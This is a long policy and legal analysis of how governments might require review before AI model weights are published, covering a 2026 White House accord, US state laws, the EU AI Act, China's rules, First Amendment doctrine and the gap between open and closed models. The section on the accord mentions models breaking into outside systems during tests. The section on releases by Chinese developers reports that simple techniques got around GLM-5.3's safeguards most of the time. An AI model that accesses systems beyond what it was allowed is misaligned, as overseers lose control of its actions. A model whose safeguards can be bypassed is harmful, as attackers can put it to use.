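On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with Trump. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. The signatories call the accord "morally binding", and it leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

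Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

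The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to the following dates, as Stan reports:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
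| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines and publish a new model's weights in January, before its auditor had examined the model.

The controls also address a different danger. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as wanting to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This responds to the summer's incidents in which companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. A company can monitor for such behavior on its own machines, but its controls do not apply when others run the published weights on theirs. Meta and Nvidia have therefore promised more oversight of their models in general, but nothing about the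 decision to publish.

The accord could still help a future filing rule. An internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee would each produce records that a reviewer could ask for. Filing a misleading account of test results would also be riskier for a company if an auditor had seen them.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are compulsory, unlike the federal order and the accord. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar approach and take effect at the start of 2027.

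SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so one framework may rule out publishing weights that another allows.

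SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so an open-weight release requires a report, as a new chatbot does.

California requires the developer to publish the report before the release or at the same time. Because the law guarantees nobody time to read the report and object before the release, it is weaker than even a notice rule with a fixed lead time. Its main effect before a release is probably inside the company, where employees have to run and write up the assessments that the report will summarize, knowing that the attorney general may later compare the report with the framework.

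New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves before deployment, without needing approval, and been held accountable for the judgment afterward. The amended act replaced this ban with published frameworks and reports like California's.

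Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits are not tied to releases, so an auditor might first look at a model eleven months after its weights went online. The audits can still influence releases in advance, because a developer that expects an auditor to examine its compliance has a reason to follow its framework all year.

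After a release, all three laws rely on incident reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. A report about published weights can warn potential victims and help defenders, but it can't lead to a shutdown of the model.

The developer of an open model will also learn of fewer incidents to report. California partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents too. A hospital that traced an attack to a particular open model could tell the state directly.

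Congress may override these state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft Senate bill would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but would also displace state AI laws. Supporters of pre-clearance would gain from that exchange, but if negotiators kept the override and dropped the blocking power, the country would lose its only compulsory frontier safety rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, although the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

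### Duties before release in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats uploading weights for others to download as one way of placing a model on the market, so its duties for general-purpose models apply to open releases. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

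A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. If a training run passes the threshold in March and the developer plans to publish in July, the notice is due by mid-April. The Act's preamble calls early notice especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. Legislators evidently considered that a release can't be undone, but they did not require developers to get approval first.

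The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. Developers that sign it prepare a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release and share it with the Commission's AI Office, but they do not have to wait for the office to approve the report before releasing the model.

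Özcan and colleagues note that because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code advises developers to add safeguards beforehand, document their models clearly and warn the companies that build on them. Mistral, which publishes many of its models' weights, has reportedly committed to the Code. But this advice helps little while users can remove the safeguards.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from preparing most of the technical documentation it otherwise requires, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, the license must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights and basic information about the model must be public. Exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

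The American framework of August reportedly covered the most capable closed models and left out open ones altogether, whereas the EU relaxes its rules only for open models it considers less dangerous. The EU's approach better fits the argument that releasing weights is irreversible. Its computing threshold, like any other, can miss a capable distilled model. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

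Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Most people who adapt a model fall below that threshold, but so does nearly everyone who strips out a model's safeguards, because removing them takes a tiny fraction of the original computation.

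After release, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Code, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within fifteen days at most for other serious incidents.

### Recalling a model that people have copied

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act borrows these terms from product safety law, where they work well for physical products. If a toaster is defective, the manufacturer can stop shipping it and ask customers to send theirs back, and it can expect many to do so because they don't want to keep a dangerous product.

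The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as a measure that aims to stop further supply, and recalling one as a measure that aims to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled. It doesn't define either term separately for models. Because both definitions describe what a measure aims to do, a developer might comply with an order by making a serious effort, even if most copies survived.

An order to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, like any other takedown, would not remove private copies. OpenAI could delete its own page and ask Hugging Face to remove other copies, and companies selling access to the model in Europe might have to stop. A recall would add little because it would depend on people voluntarily giving up their private copies.

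The Commission's power is much more useful before the developer uploads the weights. The Commission learns about the largest models early, can demand access to evaluate them, and can act urgently to keep one off the market if it finds the danger in time. Unlike a pre-clearance rule, however, this lets the developer publish unless the Commission intervenes.

### China's filing regime

Of the rules discussed here, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, come closest to requiring approval before release, but they cover services rather than the publication of weights. A company offering the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies do both before launching a public chatbot.

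The Measures apply to both open and closed models, according to Özcan and colleagues. They regulate services that provide generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, and they exempt organizations that develop the technology without offering such a service. On that wording, posting weights does not by itself appear to require a filing, but a company that downloads the weights and uses them to build a public chatbot has to file for its own service.

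A public chatbot running Moonshot's Kimi K3 in China would need to go through the filing process. When Moonshot published the model's weights eleven days after it began offering the service, the Measures did not appear to require it to file again, even though it was giving up control over the model. The Measures are even less relevant to people who download the weights abroad, because they protect the public in mainland China.

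The review also covers different things. Özcan and colleagues say the Measures focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing advanced models for unexpected behavior. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the output, correct the model and report the incident. These steps are practical for a hosted chatbot but not for published weights.

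The Measures provide for official review when a company starts a service, but not when it publishes model weights. Chinese authorities may still be able to stop a release through informal means that the Measures do not mention.

| Rule | Before a release | After a release | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No duties for developers | US open models reportedly exempt in August, current position unclear |
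| White House Accord | Voluntary internal controls | Voluntary audits and board reviews | No commitment on publishing weights |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, and a report by the day of release | Incident reports within 15 days | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Covered |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Published framework | Incident reports, and annual audits from 2028 | Apparently covered |
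| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Early notice, testing and risk reduction | Incident reports, withdrawal or recall | Covered, with lighter duties only below the systemic-risk level |
| China's Interim Measures | Assessment and filing for public services | Correction and reporting of illegal content | Publication alone apparently not covered |

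## Whether the law allows a permission requirement

A developer that wanted to publish weights without permission could challenge a pre-clearance rule in court as censorship. This dispute is sharpest in the United States, and the rest of this section covers only American law.

Congress would probably have to create a permission requirement. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies need new legislation before they can license AI models, partly because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize very important regulations. Executive Order 14409 does not substitute for legislation because it disclaims any preclearance requirement. Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous models, and Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents their analysis as a starting point for later work.

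### Why courts distrust a duty to ask permission

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that forbids a publication before it appears, instead of punishing the publisher afterward. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court described preventing such restraints as the chief purpose of the First Amendment's protection of the press.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) explains this distrust. Maryland required theaters to get a license from a state board for every film. Freedman, a Baltimore theater owner, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction.

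To punish someone for showing an obscene film, a prosecutor has to start a case and prove it to a court, whereas a licensing system makes the exhibitor take the first step. The Court also thought a censor would care less about free expression than an independent judge, "because the censor's business is to censor". Maryland's highest court had overruled the state's censorship board in every reported case, but an exhibitor with little at stake in one film might never appeal. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six.

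This reasoning conflicts with the argument from irreversibility. Supporters of pre-clearance want review first because a penalty can't take back published weights. Someone worried about censorship would see that as an advantage of penalties, because the public keeps what a speaker published even if the government wrongly punishes the speaker.

Courts do allow exceptions. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, and lost. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that the government can stop publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Publishing the weights of a very dangerous model might well do irreparable damage. But the damage would hardly be immediate, because an attacker would still have to download the model, remove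 its safeguards and obtain materials. The damage would not be certain either. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer was right to block a model with only a 6% chance of being dangerous, which is far too low to meet the "surely" requirement.

The closest precedent for stopping an irreversible publication is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the judge's decision. The newspaper's publication had also made the order pointless. Blocking one developer from releasing its weights would become pointless in the same way if another developer published an equally capable model. Mark and Scher add that the judge knew what hydrogen bombs do, while nobody had yet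 demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing system for weights less harshly than an outright ban on publication. Courts sometimes accept licensing if it follows fixed standards and procedures. If publishing weights isn't speech, the government may not need those standards and procedures.

### Two readings of the Bernstein case

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Vagle still considered the status of weights unclear in October 2026, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Much of the argument goes back to an encryption case from the 1990s, which Rozenshtein recounts in detail in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

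Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export controls required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it, and the department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and the trial court held that his source code, the text a programmer writes, was speech. It said the same of object code, the ones and zeros a computer produces from source code to run it.

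The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed about source code, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another much as mathematicians use equations. It then withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before they ruled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have borrowed its reasoning.

Rozenshtein thinks people read too much into *Bernstein*, which established only that code can be speech. In Rozenshtein's view, a particular piece of code is speech only if people use it to communicate. Rozenshtein prints a short program beside the weights of a small model. Someone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the program, but even an expert can't read the weights, which mainly tell a machine what to calculate. Rozenshtein also borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock, which isn't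 speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain it.

In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also regard publishing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher agree that weights are probably unprotected, and compare them to object code. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but according to Rozenshtein the court expressly left that question open. The case is therefore weaker support for regulating weights than Mark and Scher suggest.

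Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the disputes over code have confused algorithms with data. An algorithm is a set of instructions, which courts give the government some freedom to restrict, as with instructions for making illegal drugs. Weights are data that represent an enormous collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the curating.

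Mark and Scher would protect training algorithms but probably not weights, while Paradis would protect weights more strongly than most algorithms.

Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by pointing out that nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either. But a disc player reproduces a recording that somebody chose to put there, while a language model produces answers that nobody at the company wrote or has ever seen. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein make this point in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, noting that ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing.

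Users may have rights of their own. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the First Amendment protects models' outputs partly because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game by arguing that its object code isn't speech. But most people use models that run on a company's machines and never need the weights, so a review that let the developer keep selling access would hardly affect them. It would do more harm to the political activists who rely on open weights.

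The functional reading seems stronger for a rule about what a model can do. Paradis's Fox News example is much stronger against a reviewer who rejects a model for its politics. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also think courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. A court might therefore care more about why the reviewer blocked a model than about how to classify weights.

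### How closely a court would examine the reasons

Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that restrict speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The government must show that such a rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that are aimed at something else and restrict speech only incidentally. This test requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit, and the government often wins under it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it because of what the program did.

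Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein would treat weights the same way. They defended California's SB 1047, which would have restricted the release of models that might help cause mass casualties. They compare the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The bill would have become hard to defend if officials had rejected every developer's safety certificate without reading it, or had deliberately set a standard that no model could meet. A ban on releasing any weights with removable safeguards, even those of harmless models, might fail for a similar reason.

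Mark and Scher are less sure that intermediate scrutiny would apply. A reviewer tests a language model largely by reading its answers, so a court might conclude that a rule against models that explain how to make pathogens restricts speech about pathogens. The rule would then need to survive strict scrutiny.

The law might allow a permission requirement. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organizations, without proof that either was about to attack. Mark and Scher think that help with biological weapons is a similar danger, but that some courts may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract. Paradis agrees that the government sometimes wins under strict scrutiny when national security is at stake. A rule confined to a few well-defined dangers therefore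 has a reasonable chance of being upheld under either reading of weights. A rule that gave a reviewer a general mandate to decide whether models are "safe" would be much less likely to survive.

### A 30-day review under Freedman

Since nobody knows which reading courts will adopt, Vagle would build First Amendment safeguards into any licensing system from the start. Mark and Scher also advise legislators to assume that courts will give models strong First Amendment protection. The main safeguards for a licensing system come from *Freedman*, which requires the censor to decide within a short, fixed period, carry the burden of proof, and leave the final decision to a court that rules promptly.

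The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968) gives some idea of how short the review period has to be. Chicago's film ordinance gave the police and an appeal board 50 to 57 days to finish their review before the city went to court, and the Court found this too long.

| Procedure | Time involved | Result in the Supreme Court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's orders against obscene books | A hearing one day after both sides had stated their positions, and a decision within two more days | Upheld in 1957 |
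| Maryland's film board | No limit for the board, and four months to the first court ruling in one case | Struck down in 1965 |
| Chicago's film ordinance | 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court | Struck down in 1968 |
| A 30-day review of weights | 30 days before the reviewer had to clear the model or go to court | Untested |

Thirty days is well under the 50 to 57 days that Chicago allowed and the Court rejected, and a model takes far longer to test than a film takes to watch. The Court in *Freedman* accepted that time limits could vary between industries, and suggested that distributors could submit films well before the planned opening, as developers could with models. But Chicago's period included an appeal within the city government, and Thomas's plan has two stages of appeal before a developer reaches a court. If those came after a 30-day review, the total could easily exceed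 Chicago's.

*Freedman* would also require a reviewer to go to court if it wanted to keep blocking a release after 30 days. Under the design described earlier, the developer of a possibly very dangerous model would instead have to wait for an answer, and could ask a court to set a deadline. An agency could evade the 30-day limit by repeatedly declaring a filing incomplete, so the rule would have to list exactly what a developer must submit.

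The burden of proof would cause more difficulty, because the reviewer would have to prove that the model met the legal definition of danger. A safety case could still be part of the filing, but the developer couldn't lose merely because its argument left doubts. If Congress defined danger as a high chance of catastrophe, the reviewer would almost never succeed. If it defined danger as an ability, such as helping untrained people make a pathogen, the reviewer could present test results. Even then, the developer would win the uncertain cases, in which waiting to learn more is most valuable.

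Judicial review is easier to reconcile with the fact that publication can't be undone. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint that preserves the status quo until a judge rules, and the status quo is that the weights are unpublished. The law would still need to guarantee a quick ruling. In the Chicago case, the trial judge said he was going to get a rule changed that gave film cases priority, because people with broken heads and fractured legs mattered more. A judge with a full docket might feel the same about a case over a language model, which would also require expert witnesses. The reviewer might hesitate to bring its evidence to court, because the best proof that a model is dangerous may be a working method for misusing it. Mark and Scher point out that officials often decline to prosecute leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets.

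Mark and Scher add clear standards to the list of safeguards, because an official with unlimited discretion can favor some speakers over others. The current federal program would do badly on clarity if it were compulsory, because its threshold for cyber abilities is classified and its framework is unpublished. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. A compulsory rule would probably have to tell developers what their models must not be able to do, even if the exact test questions stayed secret.

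If a court decided that the review had nothing to do with what models express, the government could omit most of these safeguards. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion in 2002 about permits for large gatherings in Chicago's parks, although it still required standards that a court could check. Omitting the safeguards for weights would be risky because, under *Freedman*, someone who publishes without applying for a license can challenge the whole licensing system, even if a better law could have forbidden the publication. A developer could therefore upload a dangerous model without filing and escape the penalty by showing that the system gave harmless models too little protection, even though the authority could easily prove the failure to file.

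### Limits on a self-regulatory organization

Because an SRO is private, it also raises a constitutional question under the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving a private body power to govern others without adequate government control. A supervising agency therefore has to approve an SRO's rules. According to Thomas, some courts have suggested that the agency must also be able to rewrite them. Thomas would give it that power but limit its edits to the SRO's assigned subjects, require it to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes. The agency would also be able to punish developers directly, because leaving enforcement entirely to the SRO would raise the same constitutional problem.

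Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, so an AI version would be too. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint important federal officials with the Senate's consent, and lets Congress provide simpler ways of appointing lesser ones. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal law, but nobody appoints them in any of these ways. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made this argument to the courts in *Kielczewski v. SEC* and doubts that AI needs such a regulator.

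An SRO can't easily answer both objections, because closer government control makes it safer from a nondelegation claim but also makes it look more like a government agency whose leaders need proper appointments. Thomas would also let only the board remove its members, so that a president couldn't dismiss them for political reasons. Thomas considers this independence one of the plan's main strengths, while Morgan regards executive power outside the president's control as the constitutional defect.

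So far the courts have mostly sided with FINRA. Two related brokerage firms, Alpine Securities and Scottsdale Capital Advisors, made the Appointments Clause argument in federal court in Washington. Judge Beryl Howell rejected that argument in April 2026, holding that FINRA is a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The firms also claimed a right to jury trials before paying FINRA's penalties, but Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Howell lacked the power to decide this claim and said it belonged in an appeals court. The firms plan to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Congress could avoid the nondelegation and appointments problems by giving the job to an ordinary federal agency,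 as Dario Amodei proposes, but the First Amendment would still apply.

### Expulsion after Alpine

Alpine had already won one important point. FINRA disciplined the firm in 2019 for charging excessive fees and misappropriating customers' assets, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). In March 2022, FINRA fined Alpine $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion. After Alpine sued, FINRA began a second, faster proceeding against it.

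In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting review had passed. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* explains that the majority thought later SEC review was usually enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but that expulsion was an exception because it could put a firm out of business before the SEC looked at the case. The third judge, Justin Walker, would have invalidated FINRA's enforcement as a whole.

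The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that the Trump administration had opposed Alpine's request but did not defend FINRA's structure, arguing only that it was too early in the case to settle such large questions. FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers* reports that FINRA then proposed bringing its rules on when expulsions take effect into line with the appeals court's ruling.

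The ruling delayed a penalty because it was hard to reverse, the same reason people give for delaying the release of weights. A similar delay could greatly weaken an AI body that relied on expulsion. In the earlier example, losing membership made up $300 million of a $301 million penalty. If punishment were certain and the developer discounted the future at 10% a year, that penalty would deter a release worth $200 million to the developer only if it came within a little over four years. Alpine was preparing another appeal four years after FINRA first ordered its expulsion. Later cases may move faster, because much of that time was spent on a challenge to FINRA's existence. But a developer accused of publishing weights would have good reason to raise the same challenge against a new SRO.

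The supervising agency could act faster by suspending the developer directly, since it isn't a private body and the nondelegation doctrine wouldn't prevent it from using its own powers. Thomas's plan already reserves the most serious penalties for the supervisor. An SRO's refusal to clear a model would probably be easier to defend than an expulsion, because the developer would stay in business and could still publish if the supervisor overruled the refusal. *Alpine* therefore weakens penalties more than review, although a review would still have to satisfy *Freedman* if weights are speech.

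### Private agreements and antitrust law

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to keep certain weights closed and fined a member that broke the agreement, the member couldn't claim that the fine violated its right to free speech. It also couldn't challenge the agreement as a delegation of government power, because no government power would be involved.

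Antitrust law might forbid AI companies from agreeing to withhold the weights of a few very dangerous models. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and these companies would be agreeing not to offer a product that competes with the closed models they sell. They would say they were protecting the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might still accept the agreement because it is much narrower than a profession-wide ban on bidding. If the court rejected it, a competitor that proved its losses could collect three times the amount.

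Companies take less legal risk if they agree only on how to test models and each decides alone what to publish, but they then give up the enforcement they wanted.

Thomas wants Congress to pass an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety. Until it does, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government sponsor cooperation between companies for national defense. The president would sponsor a voluntary agreement, exempt from antitrust law, among AI developers to form an early version of the SRO. The SRO would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that met the approved guidelines.

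This plan could start much sooner than one that needs an act of Congress, but government sponsorship might raise First Amendment objections again. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but pressured distributors to stop selling those it disliked. If officials used federal contracts to pressure developers into withholding weights, a developer could argue that the government was censoring it indirectly. Contracts may also be weak leverage, since a company that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the government would lose little by refusing to join.

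## Releases by developers outside the rules

Even if American courts uphold a permission requirement, it won't bind a developer in Beijing. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights, so if an American reviewer blocks a model, anyone may be able to download an equally capable Chinese one a few months later.

### Who publishes the strongest open weights

In September 2026, Hedlin named GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and models from two other Chinese developers as examples of the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, has since released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company began selling access to it on October 23 and put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis scored it above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and below only Claude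 Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes better weights, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1. Closed developers may have had equally good models privately before releasing them, which would make the real gaps longer.

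Cyber abilities matter more to a reviewer than general ones, and the gap in cyber abilities seems wider. The UK's AI Security Institute measured it in July 2026 with two kinds of test, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require over ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it.

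That gives a gap of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI found for open models released in 2025. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to maximize their performance. It regards the longer figure as less certain because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warned that open models might not match the large jumps two closed models made in April.

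Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has nearly matched the two closed models that made the jumps in April. It scored 160 on an index of several cyber tests that Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 162 and 165 for the two April models and 157 for a closed model from March, but caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Barry's estimate of six to seven months counts back from October, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Counting back from its release, as AISI does, gives about five months, so Barry's and AISI's estimates roughly agree.

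Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a third method, based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, and finds a gap of 4.4 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber abilities | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months at release |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open models in general | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in October, about 5 at release |
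| Raschka, December 2026 | General abilities | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, four days before its weights came out. The model completed all 32 steps of an attack without human help in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. It did much worse on a harder test that used real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in that test, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

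If the results had been alarming, the testers could have warned software companies or asked Moonshot to wait, but no American body had the power to make it wait. Nor could the United States have done much about GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on June 16, four days after the order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. When CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, the weights had been available to download for three weeks. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February, so the order against Anthropic still withheld abilities that GLM-5.2 did not provide.

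Developers outside American rules sometimes take precautions voluntarily. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, delaying the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot says it removed hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But both companies judged their own precautions. In tests by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

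### What a few months' delay is worth

If a developer outside the rules will publish an equally good model in six months, blocking a release by a developer bound by them delays the danger by six months. The delay is often shorter than the gap between open and closed models, because most developers that publish weights trail the best closed models. When Amazon published Ergo, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for 27 days. Blocking Ergo would have achieved very little unless it was better at something dangerous. Ergo might have been better at hacking, since Moonshot says it reduced Kimi's hacking skills, but GLM-5.3 was also available. Review delays the danger by the full six months only when a developer bound by the rules wants to publish weights that match the best closed models.

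In the earlier worked example, the threshold for review rose from 0.4% to 6% when another developer would soon publish an equal model, because a block then prevented only $5 billion of the $50 billion in harm. A six-month delay prevents the same amount if the harm is spread evenly over five years. But users lose only $1 billion of the $2 billion in benefits, because they get the outsider's model halfway through the year. With the same test, review is then worthwhile if more than about 3% of models are dangerous.

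If defenders use the six months to halve all the harm that follows, the block prevents $27.5 billion of harm, and the threshold falls to about 0.5%, nearly as low as it would be without the outsider. Most of the value of a short delay therefore depends on whether defenders use it to prepare.

The best real example of a head start for defenders is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Anthropic chose to restrict access itself, but a reviewer could create the same head start by delaying an open release while defenders used the model.

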